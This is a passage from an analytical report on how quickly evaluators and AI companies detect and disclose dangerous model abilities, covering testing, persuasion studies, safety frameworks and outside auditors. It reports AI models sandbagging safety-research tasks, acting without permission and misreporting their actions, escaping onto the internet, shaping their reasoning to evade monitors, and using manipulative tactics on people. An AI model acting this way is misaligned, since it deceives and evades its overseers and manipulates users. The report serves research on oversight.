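OpenAI then gave Astra pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content, changing only the names and comments so that one looked like safety research and the other like work on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden grading items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference. When OpenAI excluded every run in which Astra's reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt, the gap shrank from six percentage points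 to 0.75.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding its ability in order to influence decisions about its release, and thinks excessive caution is the most likely cause of its underperformance. This is somewhat reassuring about the model's motives, but the same caution could produce a falsely low score on a test of bioweapons knowledge, even if the model had no plan to deceive anyone. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi reports that OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour in most of the affected sessions that staff noticed.

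Evaluators can adjust a score for open refusals by counting them as correct answers, but they can't make that adjustment when a model answers badly instead of refusing. On one biology test, OpenAI scored Astra at 63%, below the 80% it treats as a warning sign, but the score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct.

OpenAI's staff noticed the problem 14 days before Astra's release, but the company didn't publish its findings until 4 November, 62 days after the release.

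### Whether such tests give a useful warning

Evaluators arguably already give early warning of deception. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because tests showed that it acted without permission and failed to report accurately what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Live monitoring also raised an alert that month, 15 minutes after an OpenAI research model got onto the internet. Tests in which evaluators tell a model to evade oversight are especially useful because they can reveal the ability before any model uses it unprompted.

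The opposing view is that a model able to hide would pass all of these tests. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that a model faking good behaviour could have passed many of the tests OpenAI published. In July, Apollo Research found that the reinforcement learning used on commercial models makes them more likely to do whatever they predict their grader will reward, so a drop in visible misbehaviour may partly reflect better predictions of what the grader rewards.

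Both sides can accept that catching a model in a lie is informative. They disagree about how much to conclude when a test finds nothing. That depends on whether evaluators will notice models getting better at hiding before the models can defeat their tests. If this ability grows slowly, tests like OpenAI's will reveal it in time. So far it has grown quickly. On reasoning of moderate length, GPT-5.5 could control what its reasoning looked like 1.7% of the time in April, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% in July, and Astra 60.9% in September.

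OpenAI detected and published that rise, which is a success for early warning, but the rise is also a reason to trust clean results less from now on. A low score from a model like Astra is fairly good evidence that the model lacks the ability if the evaluator has also trained it on the task and examined its internals. Without those checks, the score mostly shows what the model did on that occasion.

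### Time to a first flag

These estimates are judgements for a leading developer that tests its models before release.

| Danger | Time to a first flag | Who learns first | Deadline | Chance of a flag by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising tests and writing so | 1–7 days from a testable model | The developer or outside testers | Public release | About 90% |
| Misleading users about its work | 1–3 weeks from a testable model | The developer | Public release | About 80% |
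| Evading monitors when told to | 2–4 weeks from a testable model | The developer | Wide internal use | About 60% |
| Recognising tests without writing so | 2–6 months from a testable model | Researchers with access to its internals | Public release | About 30% |
| Hiding a dangerous ability unprompted | Months, if ever | The developer's staff or users | Public release | About 15% |

The first two figures are high because evaluators already collect the text that contains the evidence. The third is lower because its deadline comes sooner. The best precedent for the last is Astra's poor work on safety research, which people noticed while using the model for their jobs. They could compare Astra with another model that did the work properly, but there may be no such model when a dangerous ability is new.

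The estimates for weapons, hacking and autonomy assume that models perform as well as they can in tests. If one new model in twenty hid its hacking ability, the chance of flagging new attacks on hardened software before release would fall only from 85% to about 82%, but if half did, it would fall to 50%.

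## Persuasion and manipulation

Evaluators can run a program to check whether a model has broken into a computer, but they have to let the model talk to people to find out whether it can change their minds. Persuasion tests are therefore slower than most hacking tests. Developers also disagree about whether persuasion belongs in their safety frameworks.

### Argument, manipulation and long contact

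In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation slightly more broadly, as any influence that deliberately gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias, inventing a deadline or misrepresenting the facts.

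Manipulation over a long period is harder to test. Someone who talks to a model every day for months may come to trust it or depend on it. The model could then exploit that relationship without any single message looking manipulative.

### Why the tests need people

A cheaper method is to have one chatbot play the user while another tries to influence it. Google DeepMind does this to count how often a model uses manipulative tactics. But Akbulut and colleagues, who work there, found that their model used such tactics more often with simulated users than with real ones. Simulated users also can't show whether real people would have changed their minds.

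Experiments on people need ethical approval. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) obtained it from committees at Oxford and MIT and a board at AISI for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, AISI's largest study of persuasion. They then collected data from December 2024 to May 2025. Researchers also can't do participants real harm, so they keep the stakes low. Akbulut and colleagues invented charities, investment funds and food supplements, and told participants the truth at the end.

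Participants' pay is a small part of the cost of a simple test. At about £12 an hour, the rate in AISI's later experiments, a half-hour study of 610 people would cost less than £4,000 in pay. Those experiments included almost 19,000 conversations, and paying participants for the talking time alone would cost roughly £50,000. AISI also paid bonuses, and paid professional canvassers £140 an hour.

A team starting from nothing would probably need three to six months. A developer that already has an approved design could repeat it on a new model in a few weeks.

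### AISI's experiments

In a study published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

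A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5, probably a much larger model, moved it by 10.5. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in training computation was associated with a gain of only 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison, which suggests that the later stages of training matter more than size.

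The researchers also adapted models to persuade. They trained a second model on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's mind most, then sent that reply. This raised the effect of a small open-weight Llama model from about 6 points to 9, level with an older version of GPT-4o. Telling models to use facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than telling them to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

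This makes early warning harder, because a developer that tests only its largest new model could miss a small but more persuasive model that somebody else has adapted. Whoever adapts it needs thousands of conversations, each with a record of how far it changed someone's opinion. AISI withholds most transcripts from its later experiments, partly because people could use them to adapt models in this way.

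The researchers estimated that a model combining the most effective methods could move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the factual claims in conversations combining these methods were inaccurate, compared with 16% across the whole study. One month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled people. AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. It also raised about 21 pence per person for charity out of a £1 bonus, compared with about 7 pence for the canvassers.

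AI's advantage over human debaters seems to come from volume. AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters they had coached. People were also poor judges of accuracy. The share of false claims they heard barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

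Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable either.

Metro's *Onderzoek* (2026) describes a Cambridge study of opinions on immigration, which found no significant difference between talking to a chatbot and watching a video of a person. This result is less favourable to AI than AISI's, but they could both be right, since AISI's human persuaders had to type.

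### Google DeepMind's tests

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a critical level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, and severe harm could reasonably result. Google DeepMind still calls the level exploratory. It argues against very costly security for such models because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself. It also tracks a lower level for weapons, but not for manipulation.

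Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test against this level. Some of the 610 participants talked to a model instructed to persuade them and given a list of manipulative tactics it could use. The others read flashcards with arguments on the same topic. The models beat the flashcards on most measures, but Gemini 3 Pro was not significantly more effective than Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind concluded that the results were not near its alert threshold, but did not say what result would have reached it.

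Only 421 of the participants talked to a model. If they were split evenly between the two versions, the test had about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 43% in the share of people who changed their minds. It could therefore detect a large jump between models but might miss a series of smaller gains. Comparing every model with the same flashcards helps, because those gains then add up to a difference that is easier to detect.

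Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro more widely, in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model was most effective on investment decisions, less effective on public policy and least on health. Results in India usually differed from those in the other two countries. A test of British political opinions, like AISI's, is therefore weak evidence about whether a model could talk an Indian saver into a risky investment.

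In the policy conversations, the model used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to. When it was given only a hidden goal and told not to deceive, it still used one in 8.8%. The explicit instructions usually made no significant difference to how many people changed their minds, and appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in people's views. Counting manipulative tactics automatically is quick, but it is a poor substitute for measuring their effect on people.

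None of these experiments covers contact over a long period. Suppose one conversation moves someone by 10 points and 40% of the shift survives a month, fading at a steady rate. If every later conversation worked as well as the first, the total shift would level off at 10 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 17 points, with monthly conversations and at about 50 with weekly ones. Later conversations would probably add less, but nobody knows how much less. A six-month trial could help answer this, but the developer would probably have replaced the model by then.

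### From an average shift to an election

Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that about one in 25 participants in a US experiment changed their stated vote after talking to a chatbot, and about one in ten in Canada and Poland. A third of the persuasive effect remained after a month in the United States. The effect on an election can then be estimated as

Change in the margin = 2 × reach × switching rate × share of the effect that lasts

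The margin is multiplied by 2 because each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. Suppose 50 million people vote and a campaign gets 1% of them to talk to its chatbot. If one in 25 of those people switches, that is 20,000 people, and the margin changes by 40,000 votes, or 0.08 percentage points. If only a third of the effect lasts until election day, the margin changes by about 13,000 votes. With a reach of 20%, the margin would change by 1.6 points at first and about 0.5 after a month, enough to decide a close election.

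Reach is the least certain number in this calculation. AISI paid its participants to talk, whereas a campaign has to find people who want to discuss politics with a chatbot. According to Metro, the Cambridge researchers think traditional campaigning still works better for reaching large groups. People also may not vote the way they say they will, and a rival campaign could cancel out much of the effect by using the same tools.

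Another mistake is to read a 10-point average shift as 10% of people changing sides. Someone who moves from 20 to 30 on a 100-point scale is still opposed. A 10-point shift would move 10% of people across the midpoint if opinions were spread evenly along the scale, but almost nobody if nearly everyone were close to either end.

The calculation can also understate the danger. A model could be dangerous without reaching millions of people if it persuades one senior official, or the staff who decide whether to trust it. An average could hide drastic changes in the beliefs of a few vulnerable people.

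### Which companies have a threshold

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion alongside cyberattack, weapons and autonomy. The version announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) left persuasion out. thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* quotes OpenAI's explanation that persuasion did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems needed solutions across society, such as standards for showing where content came from. OpenAI planned to handle the risk through its usage rules and by investigating misuse, including influence operations.

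Anthropic's current policy has no threshold for persuasion either. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), by contrast, includes harmful manipulation among the dangerous capabilities the company assesses.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation among the four risks that every company signing its safety chapter must assess. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, so they must assess it even though their own frameworks set no level for it. Akbulut and colleagues note that the code defines manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. Evaluators can't ethically cause such outcomes in an experiment, so they have to infer them from small changes in belief and behaviour.

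### Usage rules or capability thresholds

The argument for usage rules and monitoring is that harm from persuasion depends heavily on who uses a model, for what purpose and on how many people, which a company can't learn by testing the model before release. There is also no obvious score at which persuasion becomes dangerous, and the skill that helps a propagandist also helps a charity or a public health campaign. If the harm builds up slowly, a company may have time to find the accounts responsible and close them.

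thezvi finds OpenAI's reasoning unconvincing. On the critics' view, the harm may be ordinary and reversible today but won't necessarily stay that way as models improve. Usage rules also bind only a company's own customers, while a propagandist can adapt an open-weight model and run it privately. And they offer little protection against a model that influences the people overseeing it, because no customer has broken a rule. Hackenburg and colleagues include this among the risks, giving the example of people whose job is to audit AI systems.

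A threshold doesn't guarantee good safeguards. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would try to persuade people on harmful subjects such as radicalisation. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried on the most extreme topics, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. Of the three companies, only Google had a threshold, but it had judged that Gemini 3 Pro was below it.

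For election campaigns, OpenAI's approach is reasonable for now, because reach probably limits the harm more than persuasive skill does. The approach is much weaker for models that influence their overseers. Repeating a test with a few hundred people costs so little that a large developer has little excuse not to do it, whether or not it sets a threshold.

### Real campaigns as a warning

Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold two-way text conversations with the public. Monitoring these campaigns shows who wants to use AI for persuasion and how they go about it, which laboratory tests can't show. However, a company that finds such a campaign can usually see what the messages said, but not whether they changed anyone's mind, and the warning comes too late for the first people targeted.

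Laboratory tests generally give earlier warning of a rise in ability if someone runs them before release, as Google DeepMind did with Gemini 3 Pro. Independent studies are slower. AISI's comparison of models with expert persuaders came out in June 2026, about four months after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, one of those tested. Real campaigns may give the first warning of methods that evaluators don't test, such as building trust over months or running thousands of fake accounts that support one another.

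### How soon evaluators would flag a new danger

These estimates are judgements that average across the leading developers, whose practices differ more here than for any other category.

| Danger | Time to a first flag | Who learns first | Deadline | Chance of a flag by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much stronger persuasion in one conversation | 3–8 weeks from a testable model | The developer, if it tests people | Public release | About 40% |
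| Much more effective manipulation in one conversation | 1–3 months from a testable model | The developer, if it tests people | Public release | About 30% |
| A small open-weight model adapted to persuade | 3–12 months from its first use | Researchers or online platforms | Widespread use | About 20% |
| Manipulation over months of contact | 6–18 months from public release | Users, their families or researchers | Widespread harm | About 10% |
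| A large influence campaign using a known ability | Weeks to months from its start | The AI company or online platforms | The campaign reaching a mass audience | About 40% |

The first figure would be about 70% for Google DeepMind, which already has a working test, and about 25% for a developer with no threshold and no regular human studies. Manipulation is harder to flag because its effect varies so much by subject and country. The estimate for long contact is the lowest because most models would be outdated before a realistic test ended.

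## How companies test, and whom they tell

A company's staff can test a model months before outsiders know it exists, so most warnings begin with them. The company's safety framework, its published plan for testing models and responding to danger, largely determines what they do with a worrying result. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that these plans usually include a timetable for testing, conditions for halting development, and oversight from inside and outside the company. The plans differ more on how soon the company has to tell anyone else.

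### Anthropic

Anthropic's July 2026 policy requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months but sets no testing interval. Each report describes Anthropic's models as they stood on a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication. It includes every model the public can use. It includes an internal model only if Anthropic has decided that the model could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, either through misalignment (pursuing goals its developer did not intend) or by automating AI research. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically qualifies.

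Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. For an internal model, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks of either kind.

Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead. They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, only after deciding. The report needs both bodies' approval only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk rivals already create.

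Anthropic's employees provide another check. At least 200 of them receive the unredacted report, and staff can anonymously flag a breach of the policy, including to an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

The policy requires outside review of a report only if it covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the redactions are so extensive that readers can't judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, so a cautious or self-serving judgement can remove the duty to seek a review, though the Trust can still request one. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so the public may see their comments more than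 five weeks after the executives' decision.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind runs its full assessment before a model's first release outside the company, and staff draw up a response plan if the model reaches an alert threshold. The 2025 version of the company's framework named only councils inside Google, such as the AGI Safety Council, to review and approve these plans.

In the same version, Google DeepMind said it would aim to inform governments if a model reached a critical level and posed an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. So the company could keep the finding to itself if it believed its protections were adequate. The public normally learns about the tests when a model comes out, as it did with Gemini 3 Pro.

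With this timing, DeepMind can miss dangers that begin inside Google. It assesses the risk of its staff using a model once it knows that the model has reached the tracked level for stealth. But if the first full assessment comes just before release, staff may already have used the model for months.

### OpenAI

OpenAI works under two overlapping documents. Its 2025 Preparedness Framework sets the High and Critical thresholds, and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. The newer document covers risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a much lower bar than the tens of thousands of deaths in the founding proposal for this kind of testing.

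Once OpenAI has tested a model for release, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's senior leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which, as Constantin reported, dates from December 2023. It has since published parts of a new approach. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, calls for structured safety documents before the company continues any advanced run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these documents would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that the aviation and nuclear industries use, but OpenAI calls that standard an aspiration and was still writing the framework to codify it. *Managing frontier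 AI risk*, published in November, adds reviews as a model moves from research to staff use and then to release.

If OpenAI keeps to these rules, its first required check will come during training instead of near release. That would be a large improvement for catching dangers that begin inside the company, though a check of the model's behavior may not test its capabilities.

OpenAI has also added monitors that examine a model's internal activity at every token and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Running them takes about 20% more computing power. According to Constantin, they are now mandatory for reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

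The new system soon had to deal with another escape. On 20 September a research model got limited internet access through a flaw in OpenAI's network settings, and the company halted training and testing of its strongest models for 11 days. IT之家 reports that OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A warning can therefore spread quickly inside the company, but the public has to wait for OpenAI to publish it.

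When OpenAI launches a new product, it publishes details of its risk assessment. At least every six months, it decides whether its reports on its most capable models need updating. It can skip an update if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if the company plans to release a more capable one within a month. OpenAI has to reassess a model sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think its earlier conclusion no longer holds.

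### How long a dangerous model could stay secret

Suppose a company's staff start using a dangerous model that the company doesn't plan to release. The limits below come from the companies' own rules and don't include any legal duties.

| Company | Situation | Longest time before it must tell the public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Decides on the first day that the model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research | 30 days |
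| Anthropic | Decides this only while preparing its next regular report | About 7 months |
| Anthropic | Never decides this, or the danger concerns only weapons or hacking | No limit |
| Google DeepMind | Keeps the model for internal use | No limit |
| OpenAI | Keeps the model for internal use | No limit |

The seven-month figure comes from combining Anthropic's two deadlines. Suppose a report has a coverage date of 15 July and comes out on 14 August, the last day allowed. A model that staff begin using on 16 July falls outside that report, and the next one could come as late as 14 February, 213 days after staff started using the model.

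Anthropic is the only one of the three with a deadline for internal models, but the company decides when the 30 days begin. A slow investigation would delay publication, even if nobody intended to hide anything. Counting the 30 days from the first day of widespread internal use would remove this problem, because the company would know that date without having to judge the risk.

An AI company can finish training new models between its regular reports. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's August report covered its July models, and that the company finished training its unreleased Model 3 in August–September and Model 4 in September–October. Its next regular report is due between November and February. Anthropic had no duty to publish anything about the two models before then, unless it judged that either posed significantly greater risks. METR described both in November.

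OpenAI announced its suspicion about Astra's hacking ability within a day, although no deadline required it to. It has usually taken much longer to disclose misbehaviour. On 16 September it published six incidents. According to the dates in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, staff had discovered one of them 38 days earlier, another 69 days earlier, and at least two 114 days earlier.

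One of these incidents may have gone unnoticed for even longer. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that in October 2025 a model uploaded a file so that it could cite the file as a source. This appears to be one of the incidents that staff discovered on 25 May 2026. If so, OpenAI took about seven months to notice it and almost four more to tell the public.

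According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, OpenAI now aims to make such disclosures within six business days when an incident is ready to publish and within 12 when it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases can take longer. OpenAI published its findings on Astra's poor safety research on 4 November, 76 days after noticing the problem and seven weeks after announcing the targets. The targets cover only misbehaviour, so they would not apply to a test that revealed a new dangerous ability.

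### What outside testers can see and publish

Outside testers can shorten these delays if they have enough access and can publish what they find. In September 2026, after a summer of incidents, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia then signed a voluntary agreement with the White House on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight.

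Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI so far. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team access like that of its employees. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

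UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of access for evaluators. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can publish without approval. The lowest tier includes SecureBio, which does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. This arrangement is weakest for biological weapons, where public evidence is already scarce. There are good reasons to keep some biological findings secret, but a company could withhold the details without being able to block publication of the conclusion.

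OpenAI announced its programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. It chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company, and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will check OpenAI's own tests of behaviour. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will also publish findings.

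| Tester | Access and time | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR, embedded at Anthropic | Six staff since October, with access close to an employee's | No approval needed; Anthropic can request only narrow redactions |
| METR, in its study of Anthropic's research pace | 11 weeks, with internal data and interviews | Anthropic could remove anything not already public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Narrow reviews | Needs permission |
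| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models and records | Two reports; OpenAI can remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with selected models and test results | No public results on internal-only models |

METR's two arrangements at Anthropic differ in what Anthropic can redact. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) dates the earlier study from 12 August to 29 October, and METR published only a week after it ended. The terms of that study let Anthropic redact any non-public information, which is why so much of METR's evidence was missing. The embedded team's terms limit redactions to areas such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of how models are built. METR can also describe what Anthropic removed and say whether it agrees with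 the removals. Anthropic would probably find it harder to withhold as much under these terms, though some of the evidence about what is driving its progress might still fall within the exceptions.

OpenAI's arrangement has drawn more criticism. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues their access falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three former OpenAI safety researchers see the programme as a retreat from that promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access even though Altman had promised much more.

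Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, makes a similar objection in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. She points out that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

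OpenAI replies that this kind of work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to give them more access over time. A limited pilot is a reasonable way to begin with sensitive systems, but narrow access is poorly suited to finding problems nobody has thought of. OpenAI's staff noticed Astra's poor work on safety research while doing their ordinary jobs, and an assessor who couldn't read their messages or talk to them freely would probably have missed it.

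The new programmes give outsiders weeks or months, but testing just before a release is often much more rushed. Apollo, for example, had three days with Astra. Irregular published its own assessment of Astra, so readers did not have to rely only on OpenAI's summary. Longer studies can go out of date. OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in about two months, so it may have replaced some of the models in Apollo's four-month assessment before the work ended.

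### Which dangers the companies cover

The leading companies' written thresholds have surprising gaps. Anthropic tests its models' hacking ability and held back Claude Mythos Preview partly because of it, but its policy sets no threshold for cyberattack. OpenAI has detailed thresholds for cyberattack but has barely begun developing a way to assess manipulation.

Other developers' frameworks are less detailed. Meta's framework of February 2025 covered chemical and biological weapons and cyberattack. Under it, Meta would keep a model inside the company if it gave significant help with a catastrophic attack, and would stop development if the model uniquely made such an attack possible. Microsoft's 2025 framework also covered advanced autonomy. It used inexpensive benchmarks as "leading indicators" and called for closer tests of models that did well on them.

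xAI's framework of August 2025 relied partly on limits for a model's behaviour. One limit required the model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. Such a limit can show whether safeguards are working, but it is a poor alarm for new abilities, because a model could become much better at designing weapons while still refusing the same share of requests.

| Company and date of rules | Weapons | Cyberattack | Autonomy and AI research | Deception | Persuasion |
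|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | Two chemical and biological thresholds | No threshold | Threshold for automated research | Threshold for sabotage by misaligned systems | No threshold |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Critical and tracked levels | Critical level | Critical levels for AI research | Tracked level for stealth | Exploratory critical level |
| OpenAI, 2025–2026 | High and Critical for chemical and biological | High and Critical | High and Critical for self-improvement | Exploratory levels | Named as a risk, but no defined levels |
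| Meta, 2025 | Thresholds for chemical and biological | Thresholds | None | None | None |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Thresholds | Thresholds | Thresholds for advanced autonomy | None | None |
| xAI, 2025–2026 | Limits on answering requests | Limits on answering requests | Part of "loss of control" | Part of "loss of control" | Assessed |

OpenAI's weapons thresholds cover only biology and chemistry. Its 2025 framework put nuclear and radiological risks in a research category, along with sandbagging and self-copying, while the company worked on ways to test for them.

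Leading Chinese developers are harder to compare, and some of the most useful warnings about their models have come from outsiders, such as the British and American assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Indian Express reports that Moonshot, like Anthropic and Meta, has disclosed misbehaviour by its models months after it occurred. Late disclosure matters more for open-weight models because nobody can withdraw them after release.

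### How outsiders grade the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is a broad public comparison of AI companies' safety practices. Reviewers grade each company in six domains, and the index combines these grades into an overall grade.

Anthropic came first overall and led five of the six domains. Reviewers credited its transparency, governance, technical research and relatively established framework. OpenAI led in risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a wider range of outside testers. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral received failing grades, and Mistral came last.

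The ranking compares companies with each other, and the best grade in both of the index's 2025 editions was a C+. The ranking also doesn't measure how quickly a company would warn anyone. Anthropic can deserve first place for publishing more than its rivals and still have no deadline for disclosing an internal model that is dangerous only because of its hacking ability. OpenAI's lead in risk assessment may matter more for early warning than the overall ranking, though a wide range of tests helps little if the company doesn't share the results.

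### Whether companies have weakened their promises

Anthropic's early policy required a test every three months and a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months and dropped the fixed buffer. It also disclosed that it had completed its latest tests three days late, that some of them lacked basic elicitation techniques, and that the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the required buffer.

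The numbers had offered some protection. If a model was just below an alert set at one-sixth of the capability threshold, and Anthropic tested again after a fourfold increase in effective compute, the model would still be only about two-thirds of the way to the threshold. Anthropic replied that frequent deadlines had left its teams too little time to improve their tests, and that the science was too immature to justify a precise buffer. This is a fair objection to the sixfold buffer but a weaker argument for having no minimum, because an uncertain estimate can be a reason to choose a larger buffer.

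Anthropic made the more disputed change in February 2026. It had previously committed to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. Its new policy separates the steps the company plans to take by itself from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't promise to follow alone.

Anthropic's reason is that safety depends on every leading developer. If a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

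Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. If it has, or is about to have, a model past the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no rival is close, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is under control. It will also wait if it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has better protections. But it expects that it often won't have enough information to know whether these conditions apply. Otherwise, it promises only to "strongly consider" a pause when that would make its models safer.

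In September, Altman criticised companies for arguing that "we will only be responsible if other companies are responsible", Financial Express reports. But OpenAI's own 2025 framework contained a similar exception. It allowed OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones, provided OpenAI announced the change and kept its protections stronger than the rival's.

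Anthropic's argument is strongest for dangers that rivals can reproduce. If another company is about to release a model that gives the same help with weapons, a pause by Anthropic may delay that help by only a few weeks. The argument is much less convincing for a model that might sabotage Anthropic's own systems, because pausing that model would remove the immediate danger whatever other companies did. A policy could make some pauses depend on rivals while keeping an unconditional promise to pause for dangers that start inside the company.

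Changes to the thresholds also affect early warning. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The last clarified that the automated-research threshold would not count as crossed if AI progress was steady or slowing, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and admits that that point has been hard to define.

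That version took effect a week before the date of the models that METR thought might plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold. The change may have made no difference to those models, since Anthropic's progress was speeding up at the time. But a company that can redefine a threshold as a model approaches it can delay the warning, even with good intentions. Anthropic publishes a list of changes with every version, so outsiders can notice when a definition changes. It could also judge each model against both the old and new definitions for six months after a change.

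## How governments and public bodies test, and whom they tell

Some public bodies test AI models themselves. Others, such as the European Commission's AI Office, mainly receive reports that companies must send them. The most experienced government testers cannot stop a release, and the bodies with legal powers depend heavily on what companies tell them.

### The UK's AI Security Institute

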